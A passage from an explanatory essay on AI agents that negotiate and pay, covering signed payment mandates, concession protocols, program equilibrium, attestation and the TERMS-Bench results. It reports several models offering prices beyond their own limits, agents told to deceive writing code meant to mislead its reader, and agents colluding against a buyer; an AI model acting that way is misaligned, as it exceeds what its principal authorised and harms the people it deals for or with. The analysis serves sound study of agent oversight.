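4. The agent signs "closed" versions of both mandates for that order. They contain a digital fingerprint of the order, so nobody can use them to pay for a different one.
5. The user's payment provider, such as a digital wallet, compares the payment with the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token if it complies. The merchant compares the order with the Checkout Mandate and takes the payment.

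If the user is present, they approve the final order directly. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the checks to run in deterministic code, even at firms that otherwise communicate through a language model.

If the buyer signs a mandate for up to 100 and the agent agrees to 110, the payment provider refuses to pay, even if an attacker has taken control of the agent. The checks don't stop the agent from agreeing to 99 with a seller who would have taken 75. AP2's designers claim only that the limits bound the worst case even when the model chooses badly.

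Mandates can also limit repeated purchases. A user could authorise twelve monthly purchases with a total budget of $1,000. Developers may add other limits, such as a requirement that goods be refundable, but a firm that does not recognise a limit must treat the order as violating it. The user may then have to return and approve the order themselves. They may also have to do this if the agent finds something worth $102 to them when they have authorised only $100.

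A seller who knows that the buyer can pay 100 can ask for 99, so it matters who sees the maximum. In AP2, the maximum is in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment provider, the card network and the merchant's payment processor. The merchant receives the Checkout Mandate, whose standard limits cover only items and merchants. However, AP2 allows one company to play several of these roles, so a merchant that processes its own payments might receive the maximum, though only after it has signed the order and its price. The agent also has the maximum, because it drafted the mandate, and could reveal it to the seller.

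AP2 barely constrains the negotiation itself. The exchanges between agent and merchant are outside the specification's scope, as is how the agent works out what its user wants. It has no rules for opening offers, concessions or when to stop, so two agents with identical mandates could pay very different prices for the same shoes.

The essay *Where Agents Make the Deal*, whose author is starting an advisory business in this field, proposes a negotiation protocol. Agents would exchange signed offers in a fixed format, and each counter-offer would state only what had changed. The protocol would limit the number of rounds and the time, and each negotiation would end with a standard result, such as "deal", "timeout" or "escalate to human", and a signed record of the terms. This would make the form and length of a negotiation predictable, though not the price. The buyer would also disclose its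 limits before the first offer. If these limits include the highest price it can pay, the seller will learn the number that AP2 keeps out of the Checkout Mandate.

Signed mandates also provide evidence in a dispute, though that evidence may not help the principal. A buyer who signed a mandate to pay up to 100 will find it harder to claim that a price of 99 was unexpected. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) describes plans by EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, to give the firms involved in a payment access to similar evidence of what the consumer authorised an agent to do.

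Anthropic may be considering something similar. Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says the company has explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The Financial Times report, *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026), relies on unnamed sources. Colliander compares the arrangement to a power of attorney and notes that Anthropic declined to comment. NDTV Profit, unlike Colliander, describes the documents as digitally signed, which would allow other software to check them. A signed document would restrict the agent only if someone compared its deals with the document and could block those that broke the rules.

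IT之家's *Anthropic 与律所商讨 AI 代理谈判规则* cites a different unnamed source who said that Anthropic is exploring "negotiating norms" for agents whose users want different things. One open question is how wary an agent should be of other agents without becoming paranoid.

Norms could cover conduct that a price limit does not. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers have compared agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients. An agent under such a duty would be at fault for paying 99 when it could have paid 75. But a payment provider can instantly verify that 99 is below a limit of 100, whereas someone would have to study the negotiation to decide whether the agent had tried hard enough. Norms offer less certainty than a mandate, and it is not yet clear who would enforce them.

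### Protocols with foreseeable moves

The host of a negotiation, such as a marketplace, can also choose a protocol in which each side's best move is easy to work out. One candidate is the monotonic concession protocol, in which both agents start by proposing a deal. In each later round, an agent may either repeat its proposal or concede by making one that is better for the other agent. They reach a deal once either agent finds the other's proposal at least as good as its own. If neither concedes in a round, the negotiation ends without a deal.

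These rules don't determine who should concede, or by how much. A strategy that the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen introduced in 1930 does. Each side's willingness to risk a breakdown is

risk = (gain from own proposal − gain from the other's proposal) / gain from own proposal

A side with a low figure would lose much less by accepting the other's terms than it would if talks failed. The side with the lower figure concedes just enough to make the other side's figure the lower one. If the figures are equal, both concede.

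Suppose the seller opens at 90 and the buyer at 60, and both offer only whole-number prices. The seller would gain 30 from its own proposal and nothing from the buyer's, so its risk is 30/30 = 1. The buyer would gain 40 from its own proposal and 10 from the seller's, so its risk is 30/40 = 0.75. The buyer concedes because its risk is lower.

| Seller asks | Buyer offers | Seller's risk | Buyer's risk | Who concedes |
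|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | Buyer |
| 90 | 71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | Seller |
| 88 | 71 | 0.61 | 0.59 | Buyer |
| 88 | 73 | 0.54 | 0.56 | Seller |
| 86 | 73 | 0.50 | 0.48 | Buyer |

The two sides continue in this way until they meet at 80, the price that maximises the product of their gains, (p − 60)(100 − p), which economists call the Nash product. The strategy always leads there because the side whose current proposal has the smaller product concedes.

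Anyone who knows both limits and both opening proposals can compute every move. A buyer who knows the strategy still can't exploit it by refusing to concede, because the seller won't concede out of turn. The negotiation will end, and the buyer will gain nothing.

However, each side needs the other's limit to calculate the other's risk, which gives both a reason to lie. Suppose the buyer's limit is 100 and the seller's is 60. If the buyer convinces the seller that its limit is 80, they will settle at 70 instead of 80, and the buyer will gain 10. If the seller also claims a limit of 90, no price will seem acceptable to both, and they will lose the surplus of 40. A marketplace can stop agents from retreating, and could even calculate their concessions for them, but it can't verify the limits they report. Although the strategy makes offers predictable, both principals also give up any chance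 of getting more by bargaining harder.

Agents have no reason to lie about their limits when the price is fixed. Suppose a third party sets a price of 80 without consulting either agent, and they trade only if both say yes. A seller with a limit of 60 would gain 20 by trading, so it should say yes. A seller with a limit of 85 would lose 5, so it should say no. Neither agent's answer can change the price, so each does best by answering honestly, whatever the other does. Anyone who knows an agent's limit can predict its answer, and a counterpart who learns the limit cannot use it to get a better price. The agent does not need a language model, because a single line of code can give the answer.

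Limiting what an agent can agree to causes some worthwhile deals to fail. A buyer who values the good at 75 refuses a price of 80, even if the seller would have accepted 60. Any price from 60 to 75 would have suited both, so they lose a surplus of 15.

If the seller's cost and the buyer's value are both secret, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100, a fixed price of 80 leads to a trade a quarter of the time. Each trade creates an average surplus of 20, so the average gain is 5 when the times without a trade are included. That is 75% of the 6.7 available if every worthwhile trade took place. The best possible mechanism in Myerson and Satterthwaite's analysis achieves 84%, so a simple fixed price loses relatively little in this case.

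The loss can be larger if the third party chooses the price badly. At a price of 95, only an eighth of buyers would accept, and the average gain would fall to about 2.2. The third party must therefore know roughly what such goods cost and what they are worth, and must have no stake in the result.

The seller must also keep the price fixed after a refusal. If it lowers the price whenever buyers say no, a buyer who values the good at 100 may refuse to pay 80 today, hoping to pay 70 next week. The buyer's answers would then no longer be honest and would be harder to predict.

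## Letting a counterpart verify an agent's policy

A limit of 70 helps a buyer only if the seller believes it is real. The buyer's word is not enough, because a buyer whose agent can pay 100 could just as easily make the same claim.

### What would make the claim believable

The buyer could publish the agent's code. The seller could then find the line that blocks any price above 70, but would still have to trust that this is the code the buyer will run. A buyer who wants to keep the code private could show it to a marketplace or an auditor, who would tell the seller only whether the claim is true. The seller would then have to trust the auditor, whom the buyer may be paying.

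Secure hardware can do part of the auditor's job. A chip computes a digital fingerprint of the program it runs and signs it with a secret key that even the chip's owner cannot extract. The seller compares this fingerprint with the fingerprint of the program they have read. The signed statement is an attestation, which gives a counterpart checkable evidence that an agent holds certain data or runs a certain rule. Standards for attestation between agents are at an early stage. Mih's *Bilateral Agent Attestation* (2026) is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit and that expires after six months.

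The buyer could instead put money at stake, as in Schelling's bet. If the buyer forfeits a deposit of 30 whenever its agent pays more than 70, the seller can expect the agent to refuse a price of 90, which would gain the buyer only 10 before losing the deposit. A deposit of 5 would be too small because it is less than that gain. Whoever holds the deposit also has to see the whole price, including any side payments.

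A reputation can have a similar effect, since an agent with a record of broken promises will get worse terms later. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller whose excessive offers reduce its later sales even when the buyer's agent rejects them, because they show what the seller was willing to try. Xie cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester (2010) on customers who had recently paid more for an item that the firm later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months. But reputation only restrains a seller that buyers can recognise, and a software agent can easily reappear under a new name.

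### Programs that read each other

Suppose the two agents have agreed on a price of 80. The buyer must pay and the seller deliver at the same moment, and no court will enforce the deal.

| | Seller delivers | Seller keeps the good |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | Buyer 20, seller 20 | Buyer −80, seller 80 |
| Buyer keeps the money | Buyer 100, seller −60 | Buyer 0, seller 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The buyer is 80 better off keeping the money, and the seller is 60 better off keeping the good, whatever the other does. Both therefore break their promises ("defect") and gain nothing, though each would have gained 20 if both had kept them ("cooperated").

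Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed what the players choose:

1. Each principal submits a program instead of a move.
2. Each program receives the text of both programs.
3. Each program chooses a move, and both moves take effect together.

Suppose both principals submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect". The texts match, so the buyer pays, the seller delivers and each gains 20. If the seller switches to any other program, such as one that never delivers, the texts differ, so the buyer's program keeps the money and the seller gains nothing. The same holds for the buyer, so neither can gain by changing its program alone. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. It needs no court or repeated dealings, because each program checks the other before either side acts.

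Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Tennenholtz proved more broadly that programs can produce any outcome in equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as that player could secure when all the others tried to hold it down. The programs play that outcome when their texts match and punish whoever deviates. In the running example, this covers every price from 60 to 100, so two copies of a program that trades only at 99 are as stable as two copies of one that trades only at 80. Reading each other's code lets the two sides trust a deal, but they still have to bargain over which deal to make.

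Exact matching also fails over trivial differences. In AXRP's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, a Carnegie Mellon researcher, points out that one extra space would make two such programs defect against each other. Reversing the test in one program, to "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate", would have the same effect. Two firms that write their agents separately would have to agree on every character. If the buyer's code contained its limit of 100 and the seller's contained its limit of 60, the texts could not match.

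Looser comparisons are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which programs searched each other's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program's code contained such words, but it still defected.

Another approach relies on proof rather than wording. A program called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") searches all proofs up to a certain length for one that the other program will cooperate with it. Duclaux and colleagues recount an earlier result that two copies of DupocBot find such proofs and cooperate if the permitted length is large enough. This is surprising because each copy needs a proof about the other before it can cooperate, which seems circular. DupocBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its logic proves only true statements.

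### Simulating the other program

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a simpler fix. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move.

If both sides use this rule with ε = 0.05, the buyer's program pays at once 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, it runs the seller's program, which delivers at once 5% of the time and otherwise runs the buyer's program, and so on. Each level has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the average chain has 1/0.05 = 20 levels, counting the first. Every chain ends with a program that cooperates, and each level above copies that move, so the buyer always pays and the seller always delivers. Without the 5% chance of cooperating at once, the simulations would never end.

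Against a seller that never delivers, the simulation always returns "defect", so the buyer pays in only 5% of deals. The seller gains 80 in each of those deals, or 4 per deal on average, when it could have gained 20 per deal by delivering. A buyer that never pays gets the good in 5% of deals and gains 5 per deal on average. With these payoffs, a buyer would gain by cheating only if ε were above 20%.

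| The other program | Exact-match program | Oesterheld's program, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Is an identical copy | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Has the same rule and an extra space | Defects | Cooperates |
| Always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Always defects | Defects | Cooperates 5% of the time |

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In the program, the simulation takes the place of the previous round.

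A smaller ε reduces losses to cheats but makes the program take longer. At ε = 0.01, the program cooperates with a cheat only 1% of the time, but the average chain has 100 levels. That length hardly matters if each level only evaluates a short formula. But if each level runs a language model for a minute, even ε = 0.05 is slow. The average chain has 20 levels and takes 20 minutes, and about one chain in 20 has more than 58 levels. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* accounts for this time by reducing the players' payoffs as their programs take longer.

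### Language models that read and write programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read programs of this kind. They gave the models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or revealing program names, and 84% of the time after a tool had replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. It was therefore mostly following the logic rather than recognising famous strategies. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance, as Oesterheld's does.

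An accuracy of 88% would be expensive in the payment example. Suppose a buyer's agent pays every seller whose program it judges honest, and 12% of those programs keep the item instead of delivering it. The buyer gains 20 from 88% of these deals but loses 80 on the rest, so its average gain is 8 instead of 20. Newer models probably read code better than o4-mini, which came out in 2025. But the strategies came from a research library, whereas a dishonest seller would write code to mislead the agent reading it.

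Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. The agents played ten matches, and between matches each agent saw the result and its opponent's code before writing a new program. In the first match, many programs examined the opponent's code while they ran. Later programs did this much less and relied more on the history of play. The agents still adapted to each other between matches, and only about 10% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

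Only the agents told to deceive when it benefited them often wrote feints, meaning code designed mainly to mislead its reader, and they did not score much higher than their opponents. In a simulation of which types would spread in the long run, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, agents told only to maximise their own score displaced both types.

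These experiments are better evidence of models' ability to handle short programs than of how agents would treat each other in a market. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that models have probably seen classic games like these in training. It adds that today's agents are not very strategic, so they may cooperate because they don't notice they could exploit the other side.

The agents could also read each other's code in full. Duclaux and colleagues studied partial transparency, in which a program learns only some information about the other, such as its model family. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation, so a partial check may be worth having.

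### Making conflict less costly

If the buyer's agent cannot go above 70 and the seller's cannot go below 90, they lose the surplus of 40. Suppose each principal adds a clause to its agent's code that makes it trade at 80 if the limits clash and the other agent has the same clause. Each side then gains 20 whenever the agents would otherwise have failed to agree, and nothing changes when they would have reached a deal anyway.

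*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this "renegotiation". It is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change that leaves no principal worse off, whatever the agents would have done without it. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed that idea in a 2022 paper.

The clause also affects whether principals bind their agents. Binding now yields 30 against a flexible agent and 20 against a bound one, while staying flexible yields 20 and 10 respectively. Both principals will therefore bind their agents and gain 20 each, compared with an average of 15 before. But a clause that set the price halfway between the two limits could backfire, because each side could improve its price by choosing a more extreme limit.

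A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives an example in which Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob can prepare for this by telling his agent to mind Alice burning $100 exactly as much as it minds her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to succeed. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

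Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $500 in sales, the agent refuses 40% of threats, and Alice always carries out the threats it refuses. Each threat to advertise then costs Bob an average of $200, in addition to what he loses when the agent gives in. If Alice threatens to burn money instead, Bob avoids the $200 loss and Alice is no worse off.

This works only if Alice can predict Bob's agent. If she thinks it gives in to 60% of threats to advertise but only 50% of threats to burn money, she will threaten to advertise. Even if she knows the two rates are equal, she has no reason to prefer threatening to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that Bob could make the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats to advertise, but that would hurt him if Alice ignored the surrogate goal. Alice therefore needs to know of a small difference in how the agent would respond to threats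 it may never have faced. She is unlikely to find this in its past record, and she can't rely on Bob's word because he could claim anything.

Oesterheld and his co-authors tested ways to give language models such a goal, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. A simple prompt worked much less well than either of two other approaches. One was to train the model further on examples. The other was a scaffold with three steps:

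1. The model decides whether the message contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. In a fresh conversation, the model responds to the rewritten threat.

The fresh conversation matters because a model that knows nobody will get hurt might refuse more often. The scaffold and the extra training were about equally good at making the two responses match, but the scaffold had fewer side effects, such as making the model protect money from burning when nobody had made a threat. The extra training used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. The tests also measured only how the agent responded, not whether Alice would believe it. The scaffold should be easier for her to verify, because she could at least read its code, but she would still depend on the model to recognise and rewrite the threat correctly.

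### Proving the data and proving the rule

A proof about an agent helps only if it settles what the other side doubts. Xie analyses a seller whose agent estimates what the good is worth to the buyer and promises to leave the buyer a share η of that value. If the estimate is mˢ, the agent asks for (1 − η)mˢ. The buyer's agent makes its own estimate, mᴮ, and must keep a share σ for its principal. They can trade only if

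(1 − η)mˢ ≤ (1 − σ)mᴮ

Suppose both principals choose a share of 20%. The seller's agent puts the value at 100 and asks for 80. The buyer's agent puts it at 90 and will pay at most 72. They fail to trade, although both follow the same rule and the seller's cost is only 60.

The seller could offer proof that its agent followed the 20% rule, which is what Xie calls execution attestation, but this would not help because the two sides disagree about the item's value. Signal attestation, which proves what information the seller's agent had, might help. If that information included good evidence that the item lasts longer than the buyer's agent had assumed, the buyer's agent might raise its estimate to 100 and accept 80.

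Now suppose the buyer's agent suspects that the seller's agent also estimated 90 but asked for 80 instead of 72 because the buyer seemed to be in a hurry. Proof that the seller's agent followed its rule would remove this suspicion, but proof of its data alone would not.

| What the buyer doubts | Proof of the data | Proof of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the good is worth 100 | Can help | Does not help |
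| Whether the seller's agent kept to the 20% rule | Does not help | Helps |
| Whether 20% is enough | Does not help | Does not help |

Checking also has to be worth its cost. Suppose a good is priced at 80, and the buyer's agent thinks there is a 70% chance it is worth 100 and a 30% chance it is worth 50. Buying without checking gains 5 on average. If a check reveals the true value, the agent can buy only when the good is worth 100, which gains 14 on average, so it should pay up to 9 for the check. If the good were priced at 45, the agent would buy it in either case, so the check would be worth nothing.

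Proof of restraint can also lead both principals to give their agents less demanding instructions. In one of Xie's numerical examples, a buyer who cannot verify the seller's rule demands a large share of the value, and the seller lets its agent charge whatever pays best. Once the seller can prove its restraint, it chooses the restrained rule and the buyer accepts a smaller minimum share. The seller's payoff rises by 29%, before subtracting the cost of the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that this can happen, and the paper has no experiments, so it does not show how often it would happen.

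The seller's incentives to provide proof do not always match the buyer's interests. The seller may offer too little proof of its rule, because part of the benefit goes to buyers who no longer have to check for themselves. It may also be too keen to prove its data when the main effect is to justify a higher price.

### Secrets, weights and versions

A seller who inspects a buyer's agent may learn enough to exploit it. Publishing the formula-following buyer's code would let the seller wait for round 10 and collect 100, even if the buyer stored its limit outside the code.

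Simulation can reveal a buyer's price limit even if the code of the buyer's agent stays secret. A seller who can run private copies of the agent could test every price from 60 to 120 before the real negotiation starts. Each copy would have no record of the offers made to the others, so none would detect the repeated testing.

The buyer can avoid both problems by proving only its agent's price limit. A cryptographic proof or a trusted auditor could confirm that the agent will not pay more than 70, without revealing that its principal would pay 100. Xie similarly suggests letting a buyer prove the most its agent may pay without revealing the buyer's full valuation.

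Another difficulty with agents built on language models is that nobody can read a price limit in a neural network's weights. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a large network's output, so they turn to simulation. But simulating a buyer's agent requires a copy of it, which the buyer may not want to hand over.

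A more practical reply is to verify only part of the agent. The check that blocks prices above 70 might be ten lines of code, and the seller can rely on it without understanding the model. Alternatively, the model could write a short program, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, and the buyer could commit to using it throughout the negotiation. The seller could then read the whole policy, but the agent could not respond to situations the program didn't cover.

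The buyer might also show one version and run another. A signed fingerprint from secure hardware can expose the switch, but only for software that runs on that hardware. If the buyer's scaffold calls a model on a provider's computers, the provider would have to attest to the model too. Each update would change the fingerprint, so the seller would have to check again or trust whoever approved the update. Xie lists further limits of attestation, including the origin of the data. An agent can follow an attested rule and still get the wrong price from false information. A buyer could also evade the limit by sending a second, unverified agent to offer 90.

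### Verified threats

Verification can make threats believable as well as promises. A buyer can take nearly all the surplus by proving that its program will pay 61 and refuse every other price, and a seller can do the same by being first to publish a program that sells only at 99. Verification could therefore start a race to commit first, as with Schelling's letters.

A seller can protect itself by fixing its terms before it looks at any buyer's code, but only if buyers know it does this. A surrogate goal reduces the harm when someone carries out a threat, but doesn't help against a simple refusal to trade.

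Verification can also help two agents cooperate at a third party's expense. Suppose two sellers, each with a cost of 60, compete for a buyer who would pay up to 100. Competition should push the price down towards 60. If each seller's agent can verify that the other will ask for 95 as long as it does the same, neither gains by undercutting, and the buyer's gain falls from nearly 40 to 5. Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of this kind of collusion, and they treat how much agents can learn about each other as something a designer should control. A marketplace could, for example, let a seller prove to buyers that it will deliver, but stop rival sellers from inspecting how it sets prices.

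## Testing a negotiator before it is deployed

A counterpart can verify a price limit or a short program, but nobody can verify everything a language model might do within its limits. Before such an agent has a track record, running it against invented counterparts is the practical way to learn how it bargains.

### What a test has to forecast

A test is useful only if it helps predict how the agent will negotiate with counterparts and over sums of money that were not in the test. Suppose a seller's agent gets an average price of 85 from 200 invented buyers who could each pay 100. The seller can expect about 85 from similar buyers, but can infer little about how the agent would handle a buyer who can pay only 55, a buyer who lies about a rival offer, or a sale worth a hundred times as much. The tester has to include such conditions or show that the agent's behaviour barely changes across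 conditions.

### The design of TERMS-Bench

If an agent is tested against another language model, either one could have caused a bad result. TERMS-Bench, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoids this problem by using a program as the counterpart. The two sides bargain over a single price. The program has a reservation price, a degree of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The tester can see these, but the agent can't.

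Each new offer moves the program a share of the way from its last offer to its limit, plus or minus a random amount. At a share of 20%, a buyer with a limit of 100 that has offered 50 would next offer about 60, then about 68. Urgency raises the share, and an aggressive stance lowers it. The program never goes beyond its limit. A language model puts each move into words but cannot change it.

The negotiations fall into three regimes:

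- A deal is possible.
- A deal is possible, and the counterpart is under extra time pressure.
- No deal is possible, because the seller's limit is above the buyer's.

Each regime includes six families of counterpart, which are different settings of the same program.

| Family | What drives its prices | What its wording reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mainly its own limit, urgency and stance | Its true stance |
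| Taciturn | The same as Candid | Nothing |
| Expressive | More strongly, the agent's recent concessions | Its true stance |
| Strategic | The same as Expressive | Nothing |
| Stochastic | A mixture, with a lot of random noise | Unreliable clues |
| Adversarial | Hard bargaining, usually with an aggressive stance | Mostly pressure |

An agent plays 100 negotiations for each pairing of a regime and a family. It buys in half of them and sells in the other half, and it makes the first offer in half of each. That makes 3 × 6 × 100 = 1,800 negotiations. Every agent gets the same 1,800 set-ups, generated from the same random seeds, so none gets an easier set of counterparts. The baseline is three simple rules, which concede 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer.

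Zhang and colleagues ran each set-up only once per model, at temperature zero. The benchmark therefore shows how an agent's results vary between situations, but not how much they would vary if the same situation were repeated.

### What the deal rate hides

Of the 13 language models in the study, 12 closed at least 95% of the possible deals. On that measure alone, those 12 look almost equally good. The table shows results for some of the models, with failed negotiations counted as zero in the share of the surplus.

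| Agent | Possible deals closed | Share of the surplus | Breaches of its own limit in 600 impossible negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.69 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.69 | 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.61 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 0.60 | 37 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.60 | 27 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.52 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.19 | 0 |
| Rule that concedes 30% | 99.9% | 0.39 | 0 |

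Doubao closed the most deals but got much less from them than Claude Opus 4.6. With a surplus of 40, a seller with a limit of 60 could expect a price of about 88 if Claude Opus 4.6 negotiated for it and 81 if Doubao did. GPT-4o-mini never broke its limit, but it walked away from nearly half of the possible deals as well as all the impossible ones. Even the rule that concedes 1% at a time did better than GPT-4o-mini, with a 0.27 share of the surplus.

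GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6-Plus, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro offered or accepted prices beyond their own limits in some of the impossible negotiations, where no price fell within both sides' limits, but never in the 1,200 possible ones. *The Automated but Risky Game* reports the same pattern for o4-mini as a seller. Only one breach, by Qwen, ended in a deal, probably because the price was usually outside the opposing program's limit too. For example, a seller that drops to 58 when its limit is 60 loses nothing if the buyer can pay only 55, but makes a loss if the buyer can pay 59.

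The agents also handled information badly. All 13 models gained less when the counterpart's wording revealed its true stance than when it revealed nothing, by 0.01 to 0.07 of the surplus, even though the clues should have helped them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly wording led the agents to concede too much.

A good score in easy negotiations is a poor guide to performance in hard ones. Every model's share of the surplus fell by at least 27% between the easiest and hardest negotiations. The rankings also changed, with GLM-5.1 dropping from second overall to ninth in the hardest group and Claude Opus 4.6 from first to fifth.

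More encouragingly, when Zhang and colleagues based the prices on the price histories of 831 Amazon products, the ranking of the 11 models they retested stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.90). Style also varied more between models than within one model across the six families. But the counterpart was the same program throughout, so neither result shows how the agents would fare against people or other language models.

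### Changing only what should not matter

A tester can check an agent's consistency by keeping the deal the same, changing something irrelevant, such as the buyer's name, the greeting or the currency, and measuring the change in price. For example, a seller's agent might get $80 when its limit is $60 and the buyer's is $100. At 100 yen to the dollar, it should get about ¥8,000 when those limits are ¥6,000 and ¥10,000. If it gets ¥7,500, the change of currency has cost the seller $5.

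Changing which side opens is a less clear-cut test, because moving first can be an advantage. In Rubinstein's model, with both discount factors at 0.9, moving first is worth about 2 out of a surplus of 40, so a shift of that size would not be a sign of inconsistency, though a shift of 10 would.

The number of runs needed depends on how much the agent's prices vary anyway. If they have a standard deviation of σ and the tester runs each version n times, the 95% margin of error on the shift is about

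1.96 × σ × √(2/n)

Agent D sells at any whole price from 60 to 100, and its prices have a standard deviation of 11.8. After 100 negotiations with each greeting, the margin of error on the difference in average price is ±3.3, so the tester could easily miss a shift of 2. Reducing the margin to ±1 would take about 1,075 negotiations with each greeting. Agent C's dependence on the greeting is much easier to find because it always sells at the same price after the same greeting.

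Comparing prices only in completed deals can be misleading. Suppose half the buyers can pay 70 and the rest 100. When the negotiation opens with "Hello", the agent sells to both groups, at 65 and 90, for an average of 77.50. When it opens with "Good morning", the agent sells only to the second group, still at 90. The average price rises by 12.50, although nobody who bought in both cases paid more. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) faced this problem in comparing negotiations in English and Korean. With a Qwen model, the rate of agreement differed by about 14 percentage points between the languages, so the paper treats the gap in agreed prices as descriptive only. A tester should report the share of failed negotiations alongside the price.

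The language of a negotiation may matter slightly, but it shouldn't change what a good is worth. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 4,320 games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati with four older models. When the models haggled over a price, the seller gained an average of 7.1 out of a surplus of 20 in English and 8.2 in Hindi, which was not a significant difference. But a rough calculation from the published figures gives a margin of error of about 1.8 for that difference, so the true shift could be nearly 3, equivalent to almost 6 in the running example. In another game, where one side proposes a split and the other can only accept or refuse, acceptance fell from 93% in English to 84% in Gujarati. The pattern held across three rewordings of the prompt, so it is less likely that one odd phrase caused it.

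Names are the best-studied irrelevant change to a prompt. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (*What's in a Name?*, 2024) asked language models for advice involving a named person, such as how much to offer someone for a car. They combined 40 names with 42 prompts and repeated each combination 100 times. The answers tended to disadvantage people whose names are associated with women or Black people, and Black women most of all. Adding a relevant number to the prompt, such as an outside estimate of the car's value, removed most of the gaps, while adding a description without numbers had mixed effects. A tester who always supplies a market price could therefore miss a bias that appears when the agent has to value an unusual item.

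The main model in that study was GPT-4, which is now old. In *EconEvals* (2025), varying the name among 36 options had almost no effect on how impatient six models were in economic choices. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview showed a significant difference, scoring 13.0% with women's names and 12.3% with men's. Newer models may be less sensitive to names, or names may matter less for that kind of choice. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) found reason for concern in advice about negotiating. It used open-ended questions like those real users ask, then a standard ranking task that made the models' answers easier to compare.

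Researchers who want to rank models fairly often cancel out the effects of side and starting position instead of measuring them. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had each model play both sides and both starting positions, and averaged the results. A principal who only sells needs separate figures for selling and buying. In TERMS-Bench, 12 of the 13 models got a larger share of the surplus from completed deals when selling than when buying. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap was 0.136 of the surplus, or more than 5 on a surplus of 40.

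### How much a clean record proves

If an agent breaks its limit with probability p in each negotiation, the chance that it doesn't do so in n independent negotiations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no breaches is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the breach rate. The last column applies it to a firm with 100,000 suppliers.

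| Runs without a breach | Upper bound on the breach rate | Breaches this would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | About 3,000 |
| 600 | 0.50% | About 500 |
| 1,800 | 0.17% | About 170 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | About 100 |

An upper bound on a model's breach rate applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Claude Opus 4.6 had no breaches in 1,800 runs, which suggests a rate below 0.17%. But a deal was possible in 1,200 of those runs, and even the models with the most breaches had none when a deal was possible. For negotiations where no deal was possible, there were only 600 runs, so the bound is 0.5%. For those against a single family of counterpart, there were 100 runs, and the bound is 3%.

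A counterpart can also seek out the conditions in which an agent is more likely to break its limit. Qwen3.6-Plus broke its limit in 2.1% of all its runs, but in 10% of the impossible negotiations with Expressive counterparts.

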